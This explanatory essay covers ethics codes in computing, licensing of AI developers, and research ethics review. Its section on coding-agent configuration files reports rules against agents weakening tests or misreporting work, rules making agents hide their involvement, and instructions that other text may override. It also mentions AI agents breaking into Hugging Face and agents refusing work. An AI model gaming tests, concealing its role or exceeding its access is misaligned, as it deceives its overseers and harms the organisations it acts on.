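| Group | Take the data home | Unsure | Stay at work |
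|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 0 | 2 | 27 |
| Students not shown the code | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| Professionals shown the code | 5 | 3 | 41 |
| Professionals not shown the code | 6 | 3 | 47 |

About 84% of professionals in each group chose to stay at work. The code made no statistically significant difference on this vignette or on any of the other ten, for students or professionals. In case some students had ignored the code, the researchers repeated the analysis with only those who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the company description. This removed two people and did not change the result.

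The title of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, overstates the evidence. The experiment was small enough to miss a moderate effect. If the professionals had been evenly divided on a vignette, the two groups would have had to differ by about 19 percentage points for the result to be significant, and by more after correction for testing 11 vignettes. On the vignette about users' data, 52% of students who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 35% of those who did not. With so few students, this gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect.

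The comparison group had also just read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the ACM's code adds anything to a general reminder about ethics. This is a harder test for the code than a comparison with no reminder.

No replication appears to have been published by late 2026. The experiment was modelled on the 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six other studies, mostly outside computing, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

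### The students who remembered Volkswagen

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed some diesel cars to detect an official inspection and pollute less until it was over. After the questionnaire, McNamara and colleagues asked participants whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had been willing to write the test-evading software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had been willing. If remembering the story made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 77 times (p = .013).

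McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from well-known scandals than from a code. This is plausible, since the Volkswagen story shows what such software did and what it cost the company. But the experiment did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal. Those who remembered it may have followed the news more closely or already cared more about ethics. They also reported the memory after answering, so students who had already decided that the software was wrong may have been more likely to think of a real case. *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022), a review on the software research blog It Will Never Work in Theory, notes that the experiment's sample was very small. None of the participants recognised the Waymo case, so the finding rests on the Volkswagen case alone.

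Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen. Of the 105 professionals, 42 chose to write the software, 21 in each group. Reading a code that forbids dishonesty did not reduce that number, but it is more worrying that two in five experienced developers said they would help a product cheat a test.

### Having a code and enforcing it

The experiment recorded what people said they would do, minutes after they saw the code. It cannot show how a code affects students who discuss it for a term or professionals who work under it for ten years. The imaginary company also had no penalty for breaking the code, and no participant had to use the code to justify refusing a manager's order.

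Research on other workplaces suggests that enforcement matters. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. They treated having a code and enforcing it as separate factors, since a company can have a code without disciplining anyone who breaks it. According to *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of how people respond to enforcement, meta-analyses suggest that strong enforcement reduces unethical behaviour, although few studies have measured it.

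Researchers agree less about whether a code helps without enforcement. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pools earlier studies, found that codes themselves had a positive effect on decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top managers. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) proposed that a code's impact depends on five factors besides its existence, including its content and how often the company communicates about it. On this view, reading a fictional employer's code once would have little effect.

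Kish-Gephart and colleagues also found that several factors predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted intentions. McNamara and colleagues asked only about intentions, partly because the software engineering researchers they interviewed while planning the experiment were reluctant to discuss their own ethical problems. It therefore remains possible that a code affects conduct in ways that a questionnaire misses.

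The ACM receives at most ten complaints a year under its code of ethics, so the code is much closer to being unenforced than strongly enforced. Licensing would strengthen enforcement by letting a regulator stop violators from working. Conferences can also enforce parts of a code by making them conditions for publishing a paper.

### Whose interests count as the public's?

Enforcing a code more strictly would not help people whose interests its writers had overlooked. Washington and Kuo (2020), in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, compared five corporate codes, from Google, Intel, IBM, Microsoft and the data company Acxiom, with ten from associations such as the ACM and the IEEE. A team of researchers read each code closely, and Washington and Kuo checked the team's impressions against word counts.

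The words "consumer", "customer" and "client" and their variants appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the associations' codes, a set of similar length. Washington and Kuo argue that the codes promise to benefit society but treat society as if it consisted of customers. The innocent person whom the police arrested in the earlier example was not a customer of the company that made the face recognition tool, and most people whom a lender or an employer assesses with AI are not customers of the company that made it.

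Even customers can have opposing interests. Either Kuo or Washington also interviewed 30 community organisers, one of whom campaigned against caste discrimination in South Asia. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had met Dalit activists to discuss their safety on the site and was photographed with a poster attacking upper-caste patriarchy. After angry protests online, Twitter's head of legal affairs apologised and said the company had failed to be impartial. The organiser thought Twitter had sided with the people harassing the activists. Both groups used Twitter, so a duty to serve its users did not settle what the company should do.

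The word counts are suggestive, but they depend partly on a few documents. Acxiom used "consumer" most, and much of the associations' use of "client" came from the Data Science Association. Some of the ten associations, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, are campaigning groups rather than professional societies. A code can also mention clients often because it limits what professionals may do for them.

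The criticism applies less strongly to the main professional codes. The ACM begins its principles by stating that all people are stakeholders in computing, and the software engineering code includes a call for engineers to consider how their decisions affect "the least empowered". But neither passage explains how a developer should find out what those people need, or what to do when an employer disagrees.

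Washington and Kuo make a related complaint about how both kinds of code treat power. Companies wrote sentences such as "we will test" without specifying who would do the testing. Some of the associations' advice suits consultants who can turn down a client, but many technologists work for organisations that control what they do. Washington and Kuo recommend that professional societies take a position on how much ethical freedom employees really have, and that companies write separate documents about their duties to customers and to society.

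### What codes are for

Codes are meant partly to teach. The software engineering code "has an important educational function", according to its drafters, for the public as well as for future engineers. The ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society approved it as a standard for teaching. Teachers can use a code to introduce students to duties they had not considered, and the ACM publishes case studies for this purpose. If such teaching changes how people think over several years, a one-sitting experiment would not detect it.

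A code also sets out what people can expect of one another. A junior developer who thinks a product needs more testing may not know whether colleagues would consider this excessive. The code gives them all a standard that none of them invented. Courts, journalists and customers can use the same standard to judge whether a developer behaved badly.

A code can influence developers only if they know it exists, and many do not. Only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students in the experiment knew beforehand that the ACM had one. Of the 168 participants, 159 already thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important to an organisation's success. A code is unlikely to add much for people who already agree with its general values, unless it helps them apply those values to difficult cases.

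Codes may be most useful to someone who wants to refuse unethical work. Under the ACM/IEEE-CS code, managers should not ask a software engineer to do anything inconsistent with it, or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Engineers should also make sure their employers know of their commitment to the code. If a manager then asks for software that cheats a test, the engineer can object on behalf of the profession rather than from personal taste, without calling the manager a bad person.

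This defence is reasonable, but it comes mainly from the codes' own drafters, and the experiment did not test it. According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's engineers raised concerns about the cheating software with their managers but did not take them to the authorities. The codes recommend going further when managers do not act, so an engineer who followed them would have reported the software. The engineers probably lacked protection from the consequences of reporting it, and a professional society cannot stop an employer from dismissing someone.

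### Instructions for AI coding agents

Developers now also write rules for coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run tests and submit changes with little supervision. Many projects keep these rules in configuration files, which the agents read as part of their instructions. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, studied 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

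The researchers used two language models to look for statements that matched any of eight AI ethics principles published by the Australian government, and checked a sample of the results by hand. They found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

| Principle | Share of files | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Ask a person before making a change |
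| Transparency | 16.0% | Report failures and unfinished work |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of shared code |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Run the tests before finishing |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make the product work in other languages |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Avoid overloading volunteers with work |

Many of these rules resemble clauses of the software engineering code but are far more specific. Under the code, engineers have a general duty to test their software adequately, while one project forbids its agent to "delete or weaken tests just to make them pass". An agent can follow an instruction not to claim it has run a check when it hasn't, but a general principle is little help to a developer trying to work out what honesty requires.

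The rules mostly concern the people who make the software. In a closer reading of 702 samples, Gao and colleagues found that 57% mentioned developers, project maintainers or other contributors, and only 20% mentioned end users or society. Washington and Kuo worried that corporate codes reduce the public to customers, but these files often leave out customers too. Gao and colleagues also examined 93 files for fairness and found none that dealt with discrimination or bias. Most concerned translation or access for disabled users.

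Part of the explanation is that the files exist to manage work on a project, so developers had no particular reason to discuss society in them. Gao and colleagues also counted any statement that matched a principle, whatever its motive. A developer may write a rule about protecting passwords as ordinary good engineering, without ever thinking of it as ethics. The 39.4% figure therefore measures how often developers give agents instructions that overlap with ethical principles, not how often they think about ethics.

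These files suggest that some written norms are now applied during the work itself. A developer may read the ACM's code once as a student, if at all, but an agent can receive a project's rules every time it starts a task. But the project's developers choose those rules and can delete them at any time. The files are more like a company's internal policy than a professional code, because they bind only the agents working on that project and do not carry over to the developer's next one.

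Human oversight in these files is often fairly limited too. Of 95 files that Gao and colleagues examined for accountability, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, but only 15 provided for a person to review the finished work. Someone who approves dozens of actions a day may stop reading them carefully. Some projects also use the files to hide the agent's involvement. Of 15 files with rules about crediting AI, six required the agent to remove any sign of it.

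A project can use technical controls to enforce some rules on an agent, which no professional society can do with a code of ethics for people. For example, it can set permissions that stop the agent from opening a file of passwords, or run a program that blocks a forbidden command. But files that set up such controls made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related content. Nearly all the other rules are ordinary sentences, which the agent may not follow or other text it reads may override.

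Nobody has yet tested whether agents obey these particular rules. Gao and colleagues want researchers to build realistic tasks to test this. This should be easier than the experiment with human developers, since researchers can give the same agent the same task thousands of times, with and without the rule, and observe its behaviour rather than ask what it would do.

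## Should AI developers be licensed, as doctors are?

Licensing would give AI developers' professional norms the strong sanction they now lack, because a developer who broke the rules could lose the right to work.

A licence might also protect developers who want to behave well. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, argue for this with the example of a company that is building a tool to help employers decide whom to hire:

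1. Late in the project, the developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting this may make it perform less well.
2. They tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them.
3. The developers would like AI to be ethical, since they have to live with it too, but they care more about keeping their jobs. Most of them carry on.
4. Now suppose that every developer needs a licence and can lose it for unethical work. Anyone the company hires as a replacement has to follow the same code, and will refuse too.
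5. The threat of replacement is then empty, so developers can safely refuse.
6. Companies have a similar dilemma, because one that takes more care than its competitors may lose business to them. If no company can find developers for unethical work, none can gain by it, and this dilemma disappears as well.

Strümke and colleagues based the example on developers who approached them at conferences and often asked whether they should risk their jobs. Some developers evidently face the dilemma, but such conversations can't show how many. Strümke and colleagues think that adding an ethicist to the team would not solve it, because the company could dismiss the ethicist too. They also want companies to be regulated, but expect laws to arrive late and companies to look for loopholes.

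### Would nobody else take the job?

The argument depends heavily on the claim that a replacement would refuse, but an employer needs only one developer who agrees. Suppose 95% of qualified developers would refuse to finish the hiring tool, and the company approaches 20 at random. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the company has about a 64% chance of finding someone. If 99% would refuse, it still has an 18% chance with 20 candidates and a 63% chance with 100.

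These percentages are invented, but they show that a shared ethos protects developers only if it is almost universal. In the experiment on the ACM's code, two in five professionals were willing to write software that cheated a test. A mandatory licence would help only if it were enforced, because enforcement would rule out unlicensed replacements and give licensed ones a lot to lose.

A regulator would also have to decide who needs a licence. Many people who build AI already belong to another profession, and some belong to none. *In Search of an AI Research Code of Conduct* (Silk, 2019) quotes the philosopher Paula Boddington's worry about a self-taught developer "sitting in their mother's basement" and building powerful AI. Sharma, a Fordham law professor who wants to license AI engineers, asks in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) whether collecting training data or testing a model would count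 as AI engineering. She would leave the definition to a licensing board, so that it could change with the field. Strümke and colleagues would require licences only for work on medium- and high-risk systems, but they admit that companies could claim their employees are not AI developers.

Work could also move abroad. A hospital has to treat patients where they are, whereas a company can build a hiring tool in one country and sell access to it in another. In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (Gosier, 2026), Sharma says that the United States will not slow down AI development unless its rivals do, because comparably powerful models are coming out of China. Her own proposal faces the same difficulty. A country could require a licensed developer to approve every system sold there, wherever it was built, but people could still download a free model.

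Doctors who refuse unethical work may not be as safe as the argument assumes, either. Strümke and colleagues write that they can refuse without fear because the public knows their ethos. They concede in a footnote that the system is not foolproof, and they give no figures on what happens to doctors who refuse. Sharma describes American state medical boards as short of staff and money, and unable to monitor how doctors practise. If a board rarely punishes anyone, a doctor willing to do what another refused has little to fear. Sharma's evidence is about discipline, though, not about how often hospitals dismiss doctors who object.

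Sharma offers a second kind of protection, which doesn't depend on every other developer refusing. When patients sue a doctor for malpractice (professional negligence), the court compares what the doctor did with what competent doctors normally do. A doctor whose hospital demands twice as many appointments a day can reply that this would be malpractice, for which the hospital might have to pay too. American courts have declined to judge programmers in this way, partly because programmers have no licensing system. If they had one, the developers of the hiring tool could warn their managers about a lawsuit instead of appealing to conscience. Sharma expects employers would pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers another reason not to ask for careless work.

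### Who is the developer's patient?

Mittelstadt doubts that AI developers can simply copy medical ethics, because their work differs from medicine in four ways.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. The law reinforces this shared aim with a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to put another party's interests first. AI developers often have no equivalent of a patient. For example, a developer who builds a pricing model for an insurer works for a company that wants to avoid expensive customers, while the customers the model will assess want affordable cover. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals must also balance budgets, but says strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients to do so.

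Medicine also has a long history of learning from its failures. The American Medical Association adopted its first code in 1847. The Nuremberg Code followed in 1947, after Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners, and the United States reformed its rules on human research in the 1970s after abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and had no comparable shared history when Mittelstadt wrote in 2019.

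The third difference is that doctors have more help in turning principles into decisions. They seldom have to work out for themselves what "do good" requires, because ethics committees, professional boards and past cases have produced more specific guidance. A developer who has to make the hiring tool "fair" has no such guidance. One team might try to shortlist men and women at the same rate, while another might try to predict their performance at work equally accurately, and a tool may meet only one of these goals. This is a problem for Strümke and colleagues too, because if the profession's code merely requires fairness, a replacement may honestly judge the tool acceptable and finish it.

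Finally, patients can hold doctors to account by suing them or by complaining to a board that can end a doctor's career. People harmed by an AI system have no such board, and may not even know that a system was involved. The system's developers may never learn of the harm either. A reader of Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) made a related point about self-governance: doctors and lawyers work all over the country in view of the public, whereas AI developers are concentrated in a few places and often have reasons to work in secret. Schneier, a security expert, was himself unsure whether licensing AI engineers was feasible at the time.

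A licence could supply the missing accountability and, over time, more specific rules, but it would not give AI developers an equivalent of the patient, whose interests a doctor must put first. If 100 people apply for one job, the developers of a hiring tool cannot put each applicant's interests first, and a fiduciary duty to the employer who buys the tool would not help the applicants. A fiduciary duty makes more sense for an AI system that advises one person, for example about savings or health.

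Civil engineers may be a better model for the hiring tool's developers, because engineers have duties to people who never hired them. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. According to Sharma, the main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this, and held that the engineer whose seal approves a design is responsible for every structural element in it. Sharma wants the same rule for AI, so that whoever gives final approval is responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

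Licensing AI developers would deal directly with the problem of many hands. But while a structural engineer can check another engineer's calculations, Mittelstadt points out that there may be nobody who fully understands an AI system or can predict its behaviour.

Despite these differences, Mittelstadt recommends licensing AI developers. He finds it odd that society licenses professionals who serve the public but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. Because developers are a varied group, he would start with those who work on high-risk or public-sector systems, such as face recognition for the police. He objects to the belief that principles alone will work in AI as they do in medicine, where institutions such as licensing support them.

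### The licence that few software engineers wanted

Computing societies have argued about licences before. From 1993 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society worked together to establish software engineering as a profession. Their projects included a curriculum, a definition of what software engineers should know, and the software engineering code of ethics.

The Texas board that licenses engineers asked the societies to help design an examination for software engineers. In June 1998 the board recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it could issue licences, and Texas became the first state to do so. Bagert (1999) wrote in *Licensing software engineers* that licensing appeared inevitable and that the societies should concentrate on how to introduce it.

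In May 1999 the ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing "at this time" because it considered licensing premature and ineffective. The ACM stopped helping with the Texas examination that year but stayed on the joint committee. According to its own account in Communications of the ACM, it left the committee in June 2000 because the council thought the work had become too closely associated with licensing.

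The council had several reasons, which it set out there and in Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This*:

- No examination could establish that a person would write safe software. "We do not have building codes for programs," the council explained.
- The public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, which nobody could yet give.
- Under American law, a software engineer could get a licence only as a Professional Engineer, and candidates for that title had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.
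- The Texas scheme covered consultants but not the employees of companies that made safety-critical systems.

Some council members also suspected that engineering bodies wanted control over a growing occupation and the fees that came with it. But some of the ACM's advisers hoped that licensing would itself help the field mature, and a contributor to Communications of the ACM argued that it had done so in other disciplines.

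The same disagreement has returned with AI. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that courts should hold AI developers strictly liable for now. He would apply the malpractice standard later, to questions where experts still disagree and developers have to use their judgement. Sharma replies that a young field needs a profession to develop the agreed standards it lacks.

Texas had issued only 44 licences to software engineers by May 2002. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, two professors at the university wrote that four years of licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it. They had been sceptical from the start and had feared that licensing would damage computer science courses, but they reported that it had not.

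A national examination for software engineers followed in 2013. The IEEE Computer Society, the Texas board and two other organisations developed it, and NCEES, the council that runs American engineering examinations, administered it. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for the chemical engineering examination (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). NCEES discontinued it after April 2019.

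One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination, and IEEE-USA notes that many competent software engineers had not studied its subjects. A bigger obstacle was that few of them needed the licence. The council's director of exam services told NSPE, the engineers' society, that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards were not regulating software engineering.

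Many other engineers also work without a licence. *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure*, by Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton, explains that American engineers need one if they offer their services directly to the public, but many states exempt those who work for a company or the government. According to MCPmag's *Is Certification the Answer?* (2001), 44% of civil engineers were licensed, but only 8% of chemical engineers were. The article cites a forecast by the software writer Steve McConnell that perhaps 5 to 10% of programmers would eventually be licensed.

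The Texas experience is poor evidence against the mandatory licence that Strümke and colleagues propose, because hardly anyone in Texas needed a licence. It does suggest that a mandatory licence would be hard to introduce, since the most prominent computing society opposed even the limited version. A new law would also have to cover company employees, who are usually exempt, because they are the people who face the dilemma.

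### Licensing people, auditors, companies or systems

Interest in the idea has revived. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025), a surgeon's article for *Time*, proposes an oath like the one doctors take. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, called on the AI industry to become more professional. Sharma renewed her proposal in October, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the technology company Hugging Face. She told Gosier that a profession would let engineers object to an order without having to resign, but that a law requiring licences would not by itself create a profession.

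Under Sharma's plan, engineers would need a federal licence to build commercial AI products. A board that included members of the public would set technical and ethical standards, investigate complaints and withdraw licences. Licensing is meant partly to prevent incompetence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers quickly produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction. Sharma cites a review of 62 models that used chest images, which found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals were already using some of the tools.

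Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source projects, reasoning that scientists who study treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. The plan would therefore affect product development much more than research. The researchers who tried to predict criminality from faces, for example, would have needed no licence until someone turned their models into a product.

Licensed professions can also use their rules to keep competitors out. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma thinks the government can prevent this by balancing the practising engineers on a licensing board with members who do not practise, and by using antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that state licensing boards can face antitrust claims.

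Governments could instead license or approve something other than the individual developer. The hiring tool shows how the options differ.

| What needs approval | What could happen to the hiring tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Its developers refuse to finish it and cite the profession's rules | Deciding who counts as a developer |
| Auditors | A certified outsider tests it for discrimination | The company may choose and pay the auditor |
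| Companies | The company loses the right to sell such tools | Employees who object get no direct protection |
| Systems | The tool cannot go on sale until it passes a test | The regulator has to know what to test for |

Certifying auditors would be simpler than licensing every developer, because there are fewer auditors and their job is easier to define. The outside tests of face-analysis products showed that companies can respond quickly to an audit. But auditors who depend on a company for their next contract face much the same dilemma as its employees. If one refuses to approve the hiring tool, the company can look for another auditor who will approve it. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself.

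A company licence is easier to enforce than a personal one because a company has more money than an individual and is harder to hide. Sharma objects that licensing companies or models would push skilled engineers towards the large firms that already dominate the industry. A personal licence would go with the engineer to a new job or a start-up and help a new company reassure investors.

Approving AI systems, rather than licensing developers, would test the products that may put customers at risk. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed an approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold in the United States. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would work in a similar way. Neither proposal depends on an employee having the courage to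 speak up. However, a developer may notice a fault that no official test covers, and would still need protection to report it.

Health care already has competing proposals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, with a framework from the American Medical Association. The bill would license companies to provide medical care through AI, including diagnosing and prescribing without a person supervising each case. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence, granted automatically if the state did not decide within 90 days. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

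The AMA would instead authorise an AI system for a defined clinical task, based on evidence that it performs well. It does not regard this as a licence to practise medicine, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* rules out licensing AI as a physician. Nonalgorithmic, a physician's newsletter, objects that the Cicero bill would license a company while software made the decisions. A regulator could fine the company, but could not question or discipline the software as it would a doctor.

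### Who holds the licence when AI writes the code?

When Strümke and colleagues wrote in 2021, a company that dismissed a developer had to find another person to do the work. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so a manager may be able to give the work to a coding agent instead, and agreement among human developers would not prevent that.

The agent might also refuse. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) argues that AI models already apply professional ethics of their own in areas such as coding, law and medicine, and calls for tests of how they settle conflicts with general ethics. But a company that trains its own model has a great deal of influence over what the model will refuse, so its developers could not rely on the model to support them against the company as a colleague might.

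The law could still require a licensed person to approve each product before release. The company could then automate the programming, but it would need a human signature. It is less clear what the signature would certify. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licences were designed to certify a person's judgement, and that licensing rules have no way to describe work that began elsewhere. It suggests three alternatives:

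- a narrower licence for using AI in one particular kind of work;
- a licence whose holder is strictly liable for any AI output that he or she signs;
- an audit of the whole process by which people and AI produce the work.

Strict liability would give the signatory a strong reason to check the hiring tool for discrimination, but it could also tempt a company to hire someone mainly to take the blame. The Cicero bill has the opposite fault. The doctor a company names as medical director would not automatically be professionally liable for what the AI does, and so would have less reason to object. The AMA's approach, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, avoids both extremes by matching each party's share of liability to its authority, information and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, developers should answer for AI-written code only if they have enough time to test it and the power to stop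 the release.

The signatory would also need enough experience to recognise bad code, which programmers have usually gained by writing code themselves in junior jobs. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, argues that AI is eliminating the traditional junior engineering job, and expects software training to become more like training in the licensed professions as a result.

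## What can conferences, funders and ethics boards require of researchers?

Sharma's licensing plan would exempt academic research, but researchers usually need money to start, may need permission to collect data about people, and want a conference or journal to publish the result. Whoever controls funding, permission or publication can attach conditions to it.

| Checkpoint | Who decides | What they examine | Whom they miss |
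|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | The funder, sometimes with an ethics panel | The proposal and its likely effects | Anyone with other money |
| Before data collection | An institutional review board | Risks to the people studied | Projects without "human subjects", and most company research |
| Before publication | The conference's programme committee | The finished paper | Anyone who submits elsewhere or not at all |

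### Why review boards miss much of computing

An *institutional review board* is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, whose approval is required for research on human subjects. In the United States, federal rules known as the Common Rule define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them.

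Much computing research falls outside this definition. In the earlier example of the wrongful arrest, the makers of the dataset collected a million faces from public web pages without meeting anyone, and a board might well decide that a public photograph is not private information. Under the same rules, a board can ask whether volunteers agreed to have their faces scanned, but it should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as the police later arresting people by mistake.

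Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) write in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that review boards were historically rare in computer science but are becoming more common as the field overlaps with psychology and neuroscience. Critics complain that decisions vary widely between boards.

A study of the Linux kernel shows how a research project can affect people without having human subjects. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's web servers. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could hide a security flaw in a patch that looked like a small repair.

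1. In August 2020 they emailed patches to the maintainers under invented names. Some contained deliberate flaws.
2. If a maintainer approved a flawed patch, they planned to point out the flaw at once and supply a correct version, so that the bad code would never reach users.
3. They did not ask the university's review board beforehand, because they thought they were studying a process and not people.
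4. Other researchers objected when the paper became known that autumn. Wu and Lu then went to the board, which decided that the project was not research on human subjects.
5. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper.

In April 2021 another member of the same research group sent the maintainers some patches of little use. The group said the patches came from a new bug-finding tool, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, took them for another experiment and banned contributions from the whole university. The department suspended the research, and Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper. Kernel developers rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found most were sound. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches in the experiment.

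The review board's decision is defensible under a literal reading of the definition, since Wu and Lu collected information about how the project reviews patches, not about any particular maintainer. But they deceived the maintainers and took up their time without consent, and a mistake could have put everyone who runs Linux at risk. A board that treated the maintainers as subjects could have required Wu and Lu to get permission from someone senior in the project, much as security testers get a company's permission before attacking its network.

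The maintainers had an effective sanction, but they used it months after the experiment, and it also affected Minnesota researchers who had no part in the study.

Conferences sometimes catch ethical problems that ethics boards let through. In 2015 researchers submitted a paper on internet censorship to SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on computer networks. They had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to test which websites were blocked. In some countries, requesting a banned site might bring a visit from the police. After a long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems. Prunkl and colleagues take this as a sign that there are limits to what a committee can do while the field disagrees about what is acceptable.

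### Making grants conditional

Funders can act before research begins, and they can ask applicants how the work might affect society as a whole. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges each proposal on its "broader impacts" as well as its scientific merit. But Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders' wording tends to emphasise public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

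Asking directly about harm is not enough either. A British research council once required nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or social risks their work might pose. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few discussed the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

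Stanford's Ethics and Society Review supplies those specialists. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Ethics and Society Review*. It began with grants from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI:

1. Applicants add a statement to their proposal on the risks to society and how they will reduce them.
2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on scientific merit.
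3. A panel of professors from different disciplines reads the statements for those proposals.
4. The panel either approves a statement or asks for changes, and may go back and forth with the researchers several times.
5. The institute releases the money only when this process is complete.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 for small grants and six for large ones. It asked for further discussion of all six large projects and ten of the small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people a project would affect, misuse, and unrepresentative data. It eventually approved every proposal.

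All 26 researchers who answered a survey were willing to go through the review process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The people who had created the review ran the survey, which asked researchers about their own projects. Nobody compared the funded projects with similar ones that had no review. It is still encouraging that more than half reported a change in design, because few researchers redesign a project once it is finished.

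The review is close to the AI equivalent of human-subjects committees that Reich called for, but its authority comes from the grant. A Stanford professor with money from elsewhere can avoid it unless that funder also takes part, and a company that pays for its own research is not subject to it.

### The impact statement

Conferences can influence researchers no matter who pays them. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht and colleagues (2018) proposed using this influence through peer review. Reviewers would require authors to discuss the likely negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. They would reject a paper for failing to disclose negative effects, but not for having them. Hecht and colleagues hoped that disclosure would lead researchers and policymakers to work on remedies.

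NeurIPS adopted a version of this in 2020. It required every paper to include an *impact statement*, a passage describing the possible social effects of the work. It also introduced an *ethics review*, in which people other than the authors assess a paper for possible harms. Technical reviewers could flag any paper that worried them, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers.

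The conference received just under 9,500 submissions that year, and thirteen reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of the thirteen and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

The statements varied widely. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 from the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers in effect gave no statement, which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

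Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words meaning something like "positive" and 3.6 meaning something like "negative". Words for limitations appeared about half as often as words for strengths. These counts are crude, because a sentence denying any negative effects can still contain the word "negative". Statements in papers on computer vision, the field that includes face recognition, were only average in length, while those in papers on language were a third longer, even without the GPT-3 paper.

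Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Some authors gave specific cases, such as the effect of their method on parole decisions. Others named a broad area like crowdsourcing without saying what would happen there, or wrote that the consequences depended entirely on how people used the work. Some listed only benefits. Authors often described technical effects, such as a more robust system, without explaining what these meant for anyone outside the laboratory.

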